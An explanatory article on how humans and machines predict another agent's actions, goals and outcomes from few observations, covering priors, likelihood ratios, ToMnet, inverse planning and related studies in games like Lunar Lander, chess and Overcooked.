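# How Humans and Machines Learn to Predict Another Agent from Limited Observation

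## What does it mean to predict another agent, and what counts as an observation?

Agent modelling is the task of predicting what a person or program will do from a record of its past behaviour. Psychologists study how humans do this as theory of mind, the ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. Game theorists took it up in 1951 with "fictitious play", in which each player predicts an opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before. Programs that play poker, tutor students or drive among other cars need some version of agent modelling. Anyone who supervises an AI system also needs it, because they must predict a mistake to prevent it.

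*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a model of an agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of the agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general style of play. How much history the function needs depends on what the observer is predicting, how accurate the prediction must be, which situations it must cover, and what the observer knew before the first observation. A claim such as "five observations are enough" is meaningful only if it specifies all four.

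Suppose a stranger is landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a simple video game on which researchers have trained many machines and tested a fair number of people. The documentation of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a widely used version, lists four actions: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the right engine, or fire the main engine. Eight numbers describe the situation at any moment: the craft's position, velocity, tilt and turning speed, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground.

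The observer is whoever watches and predicts, and the target agent is the pilot. The pilot's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, often written π(a | s). When the craft is tilted to the left and falling fast, one pilot might fire the main engine with probability 0.8 and a side engine with probability 0.2. If the pilot's choices also depend on what happened earlier in the flight, s has to include that history. Each flight produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on until the craft lands, crashes or leaves the screen.

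A reward function gives outcomes a numerical score, which the observer assumes the agent is trying to maximise. In Gymnasium's Lunar Lander, the reward function adds 100 points for a safe landing and subtracts 100 for a crash. At every step it also adds or subtracts a small amount based on the lander's distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and it subtracts 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires. A pilot who cared more about fuel would have a different reward function and would probably fly a different route to the same pad.

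An observer sees an agent's trajectories but not the policy or reward function behind them. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), for example, the observer was a neural network that had a full view of every situation and action in a small maze world but no access to the agents' policies, rewards or identities.

### Human-like, learned and scripted policies

A scripted policy is a set of explicit rules written by hand. Gymnasium includes a scripted pilot, for example. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten scripts for a grid world, with behaviours ranging from patrolling in a circle to hunting down every green block. They then asked ten people to act out the same behaviours without seeing the code, which gave them a scripted and a human version of each.

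A learned policy comes from machine training. In reinforcement learning, the usual method for games, the pilot starts with random actions and adjusts them over a very large number of flights to earn more reward. The reward does not depend on whether the pilot flies as a person would. The trained pilot that participants saw in *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tended to drift outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the pad, whereas people first try to steady the craft above the centre.

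A policy is human-like if it behaves as people do in the task, whether a person or a program follows it. "Learned" describes where a policy came from, so a policy can be both learned and human-like. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained a simulated hand to open doors, hammer nails, twirl a pen and move a ball. They distilled recordings of people doing these tasks into a fixed set of short movements, and the reinforcement-learning agent could choose only from that set. Viewers easily identified ordinary reinforcement-learning agents as non-human but struggled to tell agents trained this way from people. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained the chess program Maia-3 to choose the move that a player of a given rating would make, which is often not the best move. So when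 an experiment finds "AI" harder to predict than "humans", the result applies to the particular learned policy it tested and may not carry over to a policy that imitates people.

### Next actions, goals and outcomes

An observer of the stranger's flight might try to predict which engine fires next, where the craft is heading and by what route, or whether it will land or crash. An observer can be good at one of these tasks without being good at the others.

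An observer can correctly infer an agent's goal and still mispredict what happens. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives an unusually clear example. It describes a program that assists pilots in a version of Lunar Lander where the pad's location changes from flight to flight and only the pilot knows it. One simulated pilot fires whichever side engine pushes it towards the pad, but ignores gravity and never uses the main engine. A few of its actions reveal where the pad is. But it crashed in all 100 test flights, so an observer who predicted a landing from those actions would have been wrong every time.

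Another of their pilots has a skilled policy but reacts slowly, because at each step it repeats its previous action with probability 0.85. An observer who always predicts a repeat will be right on at least 85% of steps without knowing where the landing pad is or that this pilot lands only 15% of the time. An observer can also predict an outcome without being able to predict actions. Their best pilot crashed in 3% of flights, so someone who always predicts that it won't crash would be right for 97% of those flights, even if they couldn't predict which engine it would fire next.

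The same gap between predicting moves and predicting results appears in human games. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) trained a chess program on 117 million of them. The program predicts a player's exact move 55% of the time, but training barely reduced its error in predicting who would win. Kumar S attributes this to blunders and time pressure. The program also predicts too few blunders, because it learns to favour the sensible moves that players usually make. A supervisor worried about failures would care most about blunders, which the program predicts worst.

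Even "the next action" needs a definition. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) had two agents run by language models share household chores in a simulator, and asked each to predict its partner's next action. The partner was often still in the middle of an action, and naming that action could look like a prediction, so the team scored the answers both leniently and strictly. More information about the partner and the objects in the house helped the agents predict the type of action, such as picking something up, much more than its details, such as which object.

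### Five observations of what?

Researchers count observations as single actions, full episodes (such as one complete flight), games, or graded test answers. These units differ greatly in size. In Reddy and colleagues' version, a flight runs at 50 frames a second for up to 1,000 steps. In Kumar S's data, a chess game has about 52 positions on average, and the player being predicted is to move in half of them.

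| Unit | What five of them contain |
|---|---|
| Single action in Lunar Lander | A tenth of a second of flight |
| Full Lunar Lander episode | Up to 5,000 actions and five outcomes |
| Chess game | About 130 moves by the player |
| Graded test answer | Five marks, each right or wrong |

The number of actions is also not a fair unit of comparison, because neighbouring actions repeat each other. A 1,000-step flight by the slow-reacting pilot contains only about 150 new decisions. An observer would probably learn more about a pilot from five actions taken from separate flights, with the craft high, low, level and tumbling, than from five consecutive frames of one descent. A graded answer is the least informative unit, like a note that the flight ended in a crash with no recording of how.

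Rabinowitz and colleagues use more than one unit of observation in the same paper. In some experiments, a past observation is one situation paired with one action, and the observer gets up to ten of these, each from a different maze. In others, it is an agent's whole path through a maze. Jha and colleagues instead showed people 20 consecutive steps and asked them to predict the next five, so the observers had to continue a sequence but did not have to apply what they had learned to a new one.

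The count also leaves out what the observer already knew. According to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on human-like chess programs, an older method of modelling an individual player needed at least 5,000 of that player's games and did not work with 1,000, while a newer one works with about 20. The newer method starts its model of the new player from prototype players it already has. Some of Rabinowitz and colleagues' observers had likewise trained on 1,000 agents of the same kind before they met the one they were to predict. An observer's prior is what it expects of an agent before seeing it act, and a good prior can replace many observations. Two studies that both report success after five observations may differ in the unit of observation, the thing predicted and the prior.

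### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, and it has to be compared with a baseline. When there are two possible outcomes, guessing by coin toss scores 50% on average, but always guessing the more common outcome often scores higher. In the recordings that Kandul and colleagues used, 60% of flights landed, so an observer who always predicted success would score 60%. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), another study of assisted piloting, the eight people who flew unaided reached the pad on 14.0% of flights and crashed on 85.8%, so always predicting a crash would score about 86%. An accuracy of 80% would be 20 points above this baseline for the first set of flights and about 6 points below it for the second.

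Predicting a chess move involves many more options. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 correctly predicts the move a person played 57.1% of the time, a measure called move-matching accuracy. They conservatively estimate that a position offers about 20 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 5% of the time, and 57.1% is very good. For predicting landings in Kandul and colleagues' recordings, the same accuracy would be worse than the lazy rule's. Kumar S's chess program scored 55.2%, but this doesn't settle whether Maia-3 is better, because the tests differed. Monroe and colleagues used fast games and excluded each game's first ten moves and any moves made in a time scramble, while Kumar S used slower games and included the openings.

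Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. An observer who gives the stranger a 45% chance of landing and one who gives 1% both count as having predicted a crash. Their squared errors differ. If an observer gives a probability p of landing, and y is 1 for a landing and 0 for a crash, the squared error on that flight is (p − y)², and lower is better. An observer who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every flight.

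Squared error has another use, which matters for any question about numbers of observations. Suppose the pilot really does land with probability q. The observer's expected error is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how much the observer has yet to learn about the pilot. More data can shrink it, but not the second term, which is the pilot's own randomness.

Reddy and colleagues' third flawed pilot is skilled but acts at random 30% of the time, and it lands on 15% of its flights. For this pilot the second term is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.128. If the flights are independent, an observer who predicts only from the landing rate in n past flights can expect a total error of 0.128 × (1 + 1/n). This is about 0.153 after five flights and 0.130 after fifty, so the extra forty-five flights reduce the error by only about 0.023. An observer who has never seen this pilot, but knows the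 game is hard and so always puts the chance of landing at zero, can expect an error of 0.15, slightly less than the observer who watched five flights with no prior.

Accuracy in predicting single actions is limited in the same way. The pilot has six actions in this version, so if its random choices are spread evenly across all six, it takes its preferred action 75% of the time. Even an observer with a perfect copy of its policy could not predict its actions correctly more often than that.

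However, the floor depends on what the observer can see. Kumar S's program scored 47.6% when it was given only the board and the players' ratings, and 55.2% when it was also given the last 20 moves and the clock. Some of the players' apparent randomness was therefore due to context the program lacked. Similarly, an observer can learn a good deal about how a particular flight will end from its first half, but not from the pilot's overall landing rate. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error in predicting human chess moves comes from real randomness and how much comes from context that no program has yet received.

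The formula also takes q to be fixed. Albrecht and Stone note that only some methods allow for agents that change as they learn. People learning Lunar Lander do change. Reddy and colleagues gave their twelve human pilots 20 practice flights and varied the order of the conditions so that further improvement would not distort the comparison. A learner's early flights may reflect a policy that the learner has since dropped.

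Situations can change as well. An observer who has watched the stranger land only in still air may have to predict a flight in wind. This difference between the situations observed and those being predicted is called distribution shift. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a new grid after 20 steps, their program predicted it less accurately. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves bounds on how accurately any observer can predict an agent under distribution shift from its behaviour alone.

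## How much can a single observation reveal?

How much a single observation reveals depends on the observer's prior. Suppose an agent in a maze can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It ignores its surroundings and chooses each action with a fixed probability, so its policy is five numbers that add up to one. An observer sees it move left once. If agents of this kind nearly always repeat themselves, the next move will almost certainly be left too, but the observer learns very little if they usually spread their choices fairly evenly.

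Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents of this sort. They drew each agent's five probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, with a single parameter a. A typical agent puts nearly all its probability on one action when a is small and spreads it almost evenly across all five when a is large.

With this prior, Bayes' rule reduces to counting. The observer starts as if it had already seen each of the five actions a times, which makes 5a imaginary observations, and then adds the real ones. After n real observations, all of the same action, the probability that the agent will take that action again is

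(a + n) / (5a + n).

| Observations, all of the same action | Probability of a repeat, a = 0.01 | Probability of a repeat, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 105 | Over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The agent's own randomness limits how well anyone can predict it, as with the Lunar Lander pilot who sometimes acted at random. When a = 3, an agent chooses its favourite action only about 35% of the time on average, so average accuracy can't exceed that. A guess with no observations is right 20% of the time, a guess after one observation 25%, and a guess after five about 27%. (The 0.40 in the table applies only to an agent that has made the same move five times in a row, which fewer than 1% of these agents do.) When a = 0.01, the limit is about 97%, and a single observation brings the observer's accuracy close to it.

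A wrong prior can lead to bad predictions. If an observer assumes a = 0.01 but meets an agent from the a = 3 group, then after one move to the left the observer will give each of the other four actions less than a 1% chance, although one of those four will come next about 75% of the time. An observer who assumes a = 3 but meets an agent that almost always repeats the same action will be too uncertain. This observer needs to see 105 identical moves to become 90% sure of the next one, while a better-informed observer would be more than 90% sure after the first.

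An observer who doesn't know which group the agent comes from can keep both priors and update the weight on each after every move. If the two groups are equally common, the probability of a repeat after one move is 0.61, the average of 0.96 and 0.25. A second identical move raises it to 0.84. If the second move is different, the odds are about 20 to 1 that the agent comes from the erratic group.

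### Choosing among known candidates

The task is easier if the observer has a list of complete policies and only needs to find out which one the agent follows. Take two candidates, A and B, that seem equally likely at first. Each observed action multiplies the odds in favour of A by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that action under A divided by its probability under B. On a logarithmic scale the ratios add up. If the agent does follow A, the log odds grow with each observation by an average of

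D = Σ π_A(x) log [π_A(x) / π_B(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions x. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number of observations the observer needs is then roughly

log(required odds) / D.

Suppose A goes left with probability 0.9, B goes left with probability 0.1, and both otherwise go right. A move to the left multiplies the odds by 9 and a move to the right divides them by 9, so D is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76 in natural logarithms. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.60, so the observer needs about 4.60 / 1.76 = 2.6 observations, or 3 in practice, to reach odds of 99 to 1.

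Now suppose B goes left with probability 0.6. A move to the left multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and a move to the right divides them by 4. D falls to about 0.23, so the observer needs about 20 observations. If the agent is following B instead, about 15 are enough, because moves to the right, which shift the odds more, come up more often.

These counts are averages, and luck matters when they are small. With the first pair of candidates, two moves to the left give odds of 81 to 1 and three give 729 to 1, but each move to the right cancels one to the left. An observer who waits until the odds pass 99 to 1 will need nearly four moves on average.

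Going from two candidates to a hundred only doubles the required log-likelihood ratio, and therefore the number of observations needed, if all the candidates are equally likely and each is as easy to tell from the true one as in the two-candidate case. It matters far more whether the candidates behave differently in the situations the observer sees. Two Lunar Lander pilots who fly alike except when the craft is spinning will look the same through any number of calm descents, because every likelihood ratio in those descents is 1.

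The agent may also follow a policy that is not on the list. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built a program that plays a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver dishes together. The program groups recordings of machine-trained cooks into a few strategies, then scores each strategy by how much probability it gave to the new partner's actual moves. If the partner does something truly new, the best the program can do is treat it as the closest strategy it knows. (Jha and colleagues' program avoids a fixed list by writing its candidates as code.)

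The partner may also change strategy partway through. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, an observer who has watched fifty moves by A will need about fifty moves by B to get back to even odds. Li and colleagues therefore take a small share of the total weight after each move and spread it evenly over all the strategies, so that none is ever ruled out. If this keeps each of two candidates at a probability of at least 1%, about three moves are enough. When they replaced the partner mid-game, a version of the program without this correction kept its weight on the first partner's strategy, and its score fell in the second half.

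### Learning a prior by watching many agents

In all these examples, someone has given the observer either the right prior or a list of candidates. For most real agents, nobody can write these down. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn its prior from the behavior of many other agents.

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. The character network reads the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a few numbers, two in the simpler experiments and usually eight in the harder ones. The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction network combines these two summaries with the current situation and gives a probability for each possible next action. In most experiments it also predicts which object the agent will eventually take and which squares it will visit on the way.

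For each agent in training, ToMnet receives some of the agent's past behaviour and predicts what it does next in a new maze. Training adjusts the connection weights to reduce a penalty of −log p for each predicted action, where p is the probability ToMnet gave to the action the agent took. ToMnet uses the same weights for every agent, so they come to encode what the agents have in common, while anything specific to one agent has to pass through the summaries. The weights therefore act as a prior, and the character summary as the updated belief about one individual.

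The random agents are a useful check on this idea because the formula above gives the right answer for them. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate copy of ToMnet for each value of a, and after one and five observations each copy's predictions were close to those of an ideal observer with the matching prior.

They then tested the copies on agents drawn with a different value of a from the one used in training. The predictions got worse, and the errors resembled those of an ideal observer with the wrong prior. A copy trained on a mixture of the a = 0.01 and a = 3 groups learned a prior that covered both and adjusted its predictions to whichever group it was observing. The test was mild because the unfamiliar agents still chose among the same five actions with fixed probabilities.

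#### Planners

The next agents pursued goals in mazes that each held four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every step and planned the best route. Given one full path through one maze, ToMnet predicted the agent's first move, its chosen object and its likely route in a new maze, and the predictions broadly matched what the agents did. It did this without explicitly inferring the agent's reward function.

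When ToMnet received only single actions from different mazes, its predictions improved as the number of actions grew from 0 to 10, but they were better than chance even with none. All the planners moved away from corners, for example, and if only one object was within reach, they all moved toward it. An observer who knows the population can therefore predict the behavior of an agent it has never seen, but only in situations where all members of the population would act the same way.

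Rabinowitz and colleagues then made 20% of the planners lazy by raising their penalty per step from 0.01 to 0.5, so that they generally took the closest object. How much one full path revealed now depended on which object the agent took. If the agent walked past nearer objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet confidently predicted that it would seek the same object in the next maze. If the agent took the closest object, ToMnet's prediction was less confident and favoured the closest object again.

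The likelihood ratio explains the difference. A lazy planner hardly ever makes a long detour, so one detour almost rules laziness out. But an ordinary planner's favourite is the closest of the four objects about a quarter of the time, so one short path is only about four times as likely from a lazy planner. Seeing one raises the odds of laziness from 1:4 to about even.

#### Deep reinforcement learning agents

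The agents in the last group were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to visit a marked square and then take a favourite object. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and then tested on 120 others. Its input for each agent was four full past episodes, plus the current episode up to a random point.

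| What ToMnet could use | Typical probability given to a new agent's true action |
|---|---|
| Current situation only | 0.33 |
| Current situation and this episode so far | 0.38 |
| Current situation and past episodes | 0.42 |
| All three | 0.48 |

These figures are geometric means, converted from the average penalties that Rabinowitz and colleagues report. A uniform guess over five actions would give 0.20, so ToMnet's prior was useful even with no history. Information about the individual agent improved the figure by about the same amount again. When they gave ToMnet another agent's character summary, the figure dropped to 0.18, worse than both a uniform guess and the prior with no history.

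ToMnet's figure was 0.49 for the agents it had trained on, almost the same as for the new ones. This is only limited evidence of generalisation, because the new agents were very similar to the old ones. The 120 agents in each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, each used four times with the objects relabelled so that it seemed to prefer a different one each time. The two sets of networks had the same designs, tasks and training method, and differed only in the random numbers used in training.

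ToMnet picked up a distinction its makers hadn't built in. It divided the agents without memory into two groups, and Rabinowitz and colleagues investigated the split and found that one group followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. But ToMnet could not infer which object a blind agent preferred, because blind agents can't steer towards their favourite object and so their behaviour carries no information about it. In that case ToMnet fell back on its prior.

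ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which psychologists ask a child where a doll will look for a toy that someone moved while the doll was away. In ToMnet's version, the agent saw its favourite object but had to go to the marked square first. Sometimes the objects swapped places while they were out of the agent's sight. When they did, ToMnet predicted that the agent would return to where the object had been, even though ToMnet could see the whole maze.

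How much this shows is disputed. A replication described in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) attributes such success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which came from false-belief scenarios. That can't be the whole explanation for the original model, which made much the same predictions after training in mazes without any swaps. It may have learned only that agents don't react to distant things, which predicts behaviour nearly as well as understanding beliefs would, at least in these mazes.

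#### What the few observations cost

ToMnet needed only a few observations of each new agent because it had already trained extensively on similar agents. Except for the random agents, training ran for 2 million steps with 16 agents in each, or 32 million encounters. Each reinforcement-learning agent had also trained for more than 100 million steps before ToMnet observed it. This much training is easier to justify for an observer who will meet thousands of agents of one kind, because it helps with all of them, than for someone who has to predict a single unusual agent and may have no similar agents to train on.

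### Successors and unfamiliar agents

Most of the follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 moved from mazes to shared kitchens and used test agents similar to the training agents. In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) adapted ToMnet to an observer that is itself one of the cooks. They trained it on 21,000 recorded games between cooks with seven different reward functions. The observer's accuracy in predicting a teammate's next action stopped improving once it had about 40 steps from one earlier game and the last 10 steps of the current one. This is little evidence, since a full game lasts up to 200 steps, but the teammates had the same seven reward functions as in training, so the observer was in effect choosing among seven familiar options.

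Predicting well after 40 steps also didn't guarantee playing well. When Sequeira and colleagues' cook had to learn about its teammate during the game, it scored 12.5 points per game, against 10.6 for a version that didn't model the teammate, a difference within the margin of error. When it started with evidence from four earlier games with the same kind of teammate, it scored 23.5 against 10.9.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) uses learned summaries of a partner that change as the partner moves. When the partner walks towards the dishes, plans involving dishes become more probable and plans involving onions less so. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) sort known partners into groups, and their program works out which group a new partner resembles. In their hardest kitchen, scores with new partners rose as they enlarged the training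 pool from 5 partners to 75. The same learning algorithm, with different randomly altered rewards, produced both the training partners and the new ones.

A wider range of training agents also helped in *Divergent Paths* (2026), which predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. The measure is AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. For an AI model left out of training, AUC averaged 0.795 when the predictor had trained on one other model and 0.835 when it had trained on two. It was about 0.86 for models included in training. But on benchmarks left out of training, the predictor did no better than one whose text-reading component had no such training.

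In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) deliberately used different populations of agents for training and testing. The training agents were 13 language models playing bargaining and negotiation games under identical instructions. The test agents were 91 programs that students had built for a competition. These all ran on two closely related Google models but had different prompts, control logic and hand-written rules. In the bargaining game, two players try to agree on how to split a sum of money, which usually loses value with each round of delay. The observer had to predict whether the target agent would accept the current offer.

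| Complete earlier games seen | AUC in bargaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 |
| 2 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.754 |
| 8 | 0.793 |
| 16 | 0.831 |

From two games onwards, each doubling of the number of games added a little under 0.04, with no sign of levelling off by 16. In the negotiation game, where a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, the best version scored 0.808 with no games and only 0.852 after 16. The prior was already good, so the observer had less to learn. Each negotiation game was also less informative, with about 1.3 accept-or-reject decisions, compared with 3 in bargaining.

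Shapira and colleagues also gave the same earlier games to a large language model and asked it directly for a prediction. It did worse in both games, and in negotiation with no earlier games it scored 0.486, no better than guessing. Part of the gap is probably due to this predictor having no access to the games of the 13 training agents, but it also worked in a different way.

These results show that a learned prior can remain useful when the agents are built differently from those in training. But the change was limited, because the rules of the games stayed the same and four of the 13 training models were earlier members of the Google family that the students used. The paper gives no score for an observer trained on other student programs, so it is unclear how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

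Two kitchen studies involve a larger change, but they measure how well a program plays with its partner, not how well it predicts its partner's moves. Li and colleagues trained a program only with machine partners, then paired it with people in an experiment with 119 participants. Teams with this program scored higher than teams with either of two rival programs. That is encouraging, but a program can score well with a person even if it would often mispredict that person's next move.

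In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained programs to adapt to a teammate from the history of play. They used 80 teammates with learned policies for training, then tested the programs with teammates that followed scripted policies. The programs' scores stayed flat over 100 episodes with the same teammate. The two main methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and a program that acted at random also averaged 7.4. Longer histories and larger networks helped only slightly, and showing the programs their teammate's actions directly gave mixed results. Jing and colleagues report that the programs also failed with new teammates whose policies were learned, so the switch to scripted teammates can't be the only cause. The programs may never have learned to use evidence about a partner, in which case no number of observations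 would have helped them.

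## How do people infer what another agent will do from a few actions?

People can often guess where a stranger is heading after a few steps, even in a place they have never seen. ToMnet could do something similar in mazes, but only after millions of encounters with agents of the same kind. One explanation is that people start with a general-purpose prior that any new agent will take an efficient route to whatever it wants. They can then work out which goal would make its actions efficient. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this idea into a mathematical model and compared the model's inferences with people's judgements.

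### Working backwards from actions to goals

Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to find the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last term is the observer's prior over goals. The term before it is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, and to calculate it the observer needs a theory of how agents choose. If the theory allowed no mistakes, a single misstep would rule out the agent's true goal. Baker and colleagues therefore assume noisy rationality, which means that the agent usually takes the best action, sometimes takes a slightly worse one and rarely takes a much worse one:

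π(a | s, g) = exp[β Q(s, a, g)] / Σ exp[β Q(s, a′, g)].

Here g is the goal, Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. In their mazes, an action has a lower value if it leaves the agent with a longer route to the goal. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

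Suppose an agent is 2 steps from one food stall and 6 steps from another, and loses 1 point per step. The observer thinks the agent is equally likely to value the far stall's food 6 points more than the near stall's or 6 points less. For simplicity, we treat the whole trip as one choice and set β to 0.5. An agent that prefers the far stall's food gains 6 points by going there but loses 4 on the extra steps, so it goes there with probability 0.73. An agent that prefers the near stall's food would be 10 points worse off at the far stall, so it goes there with probability 0.007. A walk to the far stall therefore makes the odds 109 to 1 that the agent prefers the food there. A walk to the near stall makes the odds only 3.7 to 1 that the agent prefers the near stall's food, because an agent that prefers the far stall's food still goes to the near stall 27% of the time.

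| β | Odds that it prefers the far stall, if it goes there | Odds that it prefers the near stall, if it goes there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 109 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 1 | About 19,000 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |

As with ToMnet's planners, a detour reveals more than a short trip, but how much more depends on β. When β is 0.1, the agent makes so many poor choices that the detour reveals barely more.

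### Tests against human judgements

In the first of three experiments, Baker and colleagues told 16 people that a moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places in a maze, marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in front of B, and others had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, people thought it was less likely to be heading for B, since going through the gap would have been a quicker way there. The same movement around a solid wall did not make B seem less likely.

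The best version of the model, which lets the agent change its goal occasionally, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. A crude rule, that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. Their predictions differed clearly on only a few trials, in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier route favoured A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B on these trials, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the crude rule predicts about equal ratings. In the second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

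The third experiment is the most relevant to prediction from a few observations. Twenty-three people watched one to four complete paths by the same alien, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. In some conditions, every path bent through the same square for no visible reason. People then expected the alien to pass through that square again, and became more confident with each path they saw. When a wall explained the bend, they expected the direct route. The predictions of a model that allows for one stop along the way correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, while those of the crude rule, adapted to this task, correlated at 0.54.

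These correlations measure how well a model reproduces people's judgements, not whether the judgements are right. Baker and colleagues drew the paths themselves, so there was no independent agent to check the judgements against. They also fitted β to the ratings. The version with changing goals fitted best in the first two experiments, and the version with stops fitted best in the third. Still, the effect of the gap in the wall is hard to explain unless people consider what the agent could have done instead.

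Infants seem to make part of the same assumption. Baker and colleagues describe experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others in which infants aged six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after its surroundings changed. Liu and Spelke (2016) write that by age five, children explain actions by assuming that people plan for the most reward at the least cost. They add that the origins of this ability remain uncertain.

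An agent can also be efficient but mistaken. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs to the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one of their scenarios, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck, walks past it to look around a corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, which is not there that day. An observer can then predict from one short walk that the student will choose the Mexican truck when it is there.

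Over 73 scenarios, this model's inferences correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.91 for what the agent wanted and 0.78 for what it had believed. A version in which agents never hold false beliefs correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, and a version in which walking takes no effort correlated at 0.75 and 0.10. A set of simple motion cues, fitted to the ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs but reached only 0.62 on desires.

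The evidence is a little weaker than it looks from these figures. The 73 scenarios belong to seven basic types, and within each type the model's predictions were almost unrelated to people's ratings of desires, so for desires the study is closer to seven tests than 73. The analysis also left out five scenarios in which the agent's actions did not fit those of a rational agent, which might have shown what people conclude when an agent does not act efficiently.

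To infer a goal from an efficient action, an observer has to know which actions take little energy, and more recent work studies this using agents with bodies instead of dots. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) had 60 people infer goals and actions in scenes where someone rearranges blocks. In their model, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with the energy its movements need, and the model's predictions closely matched people's inferences. The model also simulates gravity, so it accounts for the moves a builder saves when pulling out one block makes the blocks above it drop into place. A version without gravity, which misses these savings, matched people's judgements less well.

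### How long people choose to watch

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how much people saw. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, let their 222 participants decide. Participants had to reach a treasure chest, which was often behind a coloured barrier. To pass the barrier, they needed an amulet that only one of several wizards had. A computer-controlled character knew which wizard had it. On each turn, participants could watch this character take a step or take a step themselves, which carried a larger penalty.

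On one map, people watched 2.86 steps on average before setting off, because the character's third step was a turn that showed which wizard was the right one. With two more wizards on the same map, people watched 7.0 steps. On another map, they stopped watching after about four steps, once they could tell from the character's goal that the rest of its route wouldn't help them. When the wizards were close to the participant and far from the character, most people didn't watch at all.

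In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended the game to four experiments and kept data from 298 of 321 recruits. Participants lost 1 point for each step they watched, 3 for each step they moved and 5 for questioning a wizard. Their unspent points counted towards a cash bonus. The first experiment had one chest and one expert character. The later ones added more chests, then a second expert, then a novice who didn't know where the amulet was.

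Their model compares the cost of setting off now with the expected cost of watching first, which is

Σ pᵢ (c Tᵢ + Cᵢ).

Each i is a hypothesis about what the character wants and knows, and pᵢ is its probability given the steps so far, calculated by inverse planning. Tᵢ is the number of further steps needed to show which wizard has the amulet or to disprove the hypothesis. The participant loses c points for each step they watch and Cᵢ points for their own route afterwards. If two hypotheses are equally likely, and the answer will come after 2 steps under one and 6 under the other, the participant will watch for 4 steps on average. At 1 point per step, plus 20 points for the route, watching first loses 24 points on average. Watching is worthwhile if setting off now, with the risk of visiting the wrong wizard, would lose more than 24 points on average.

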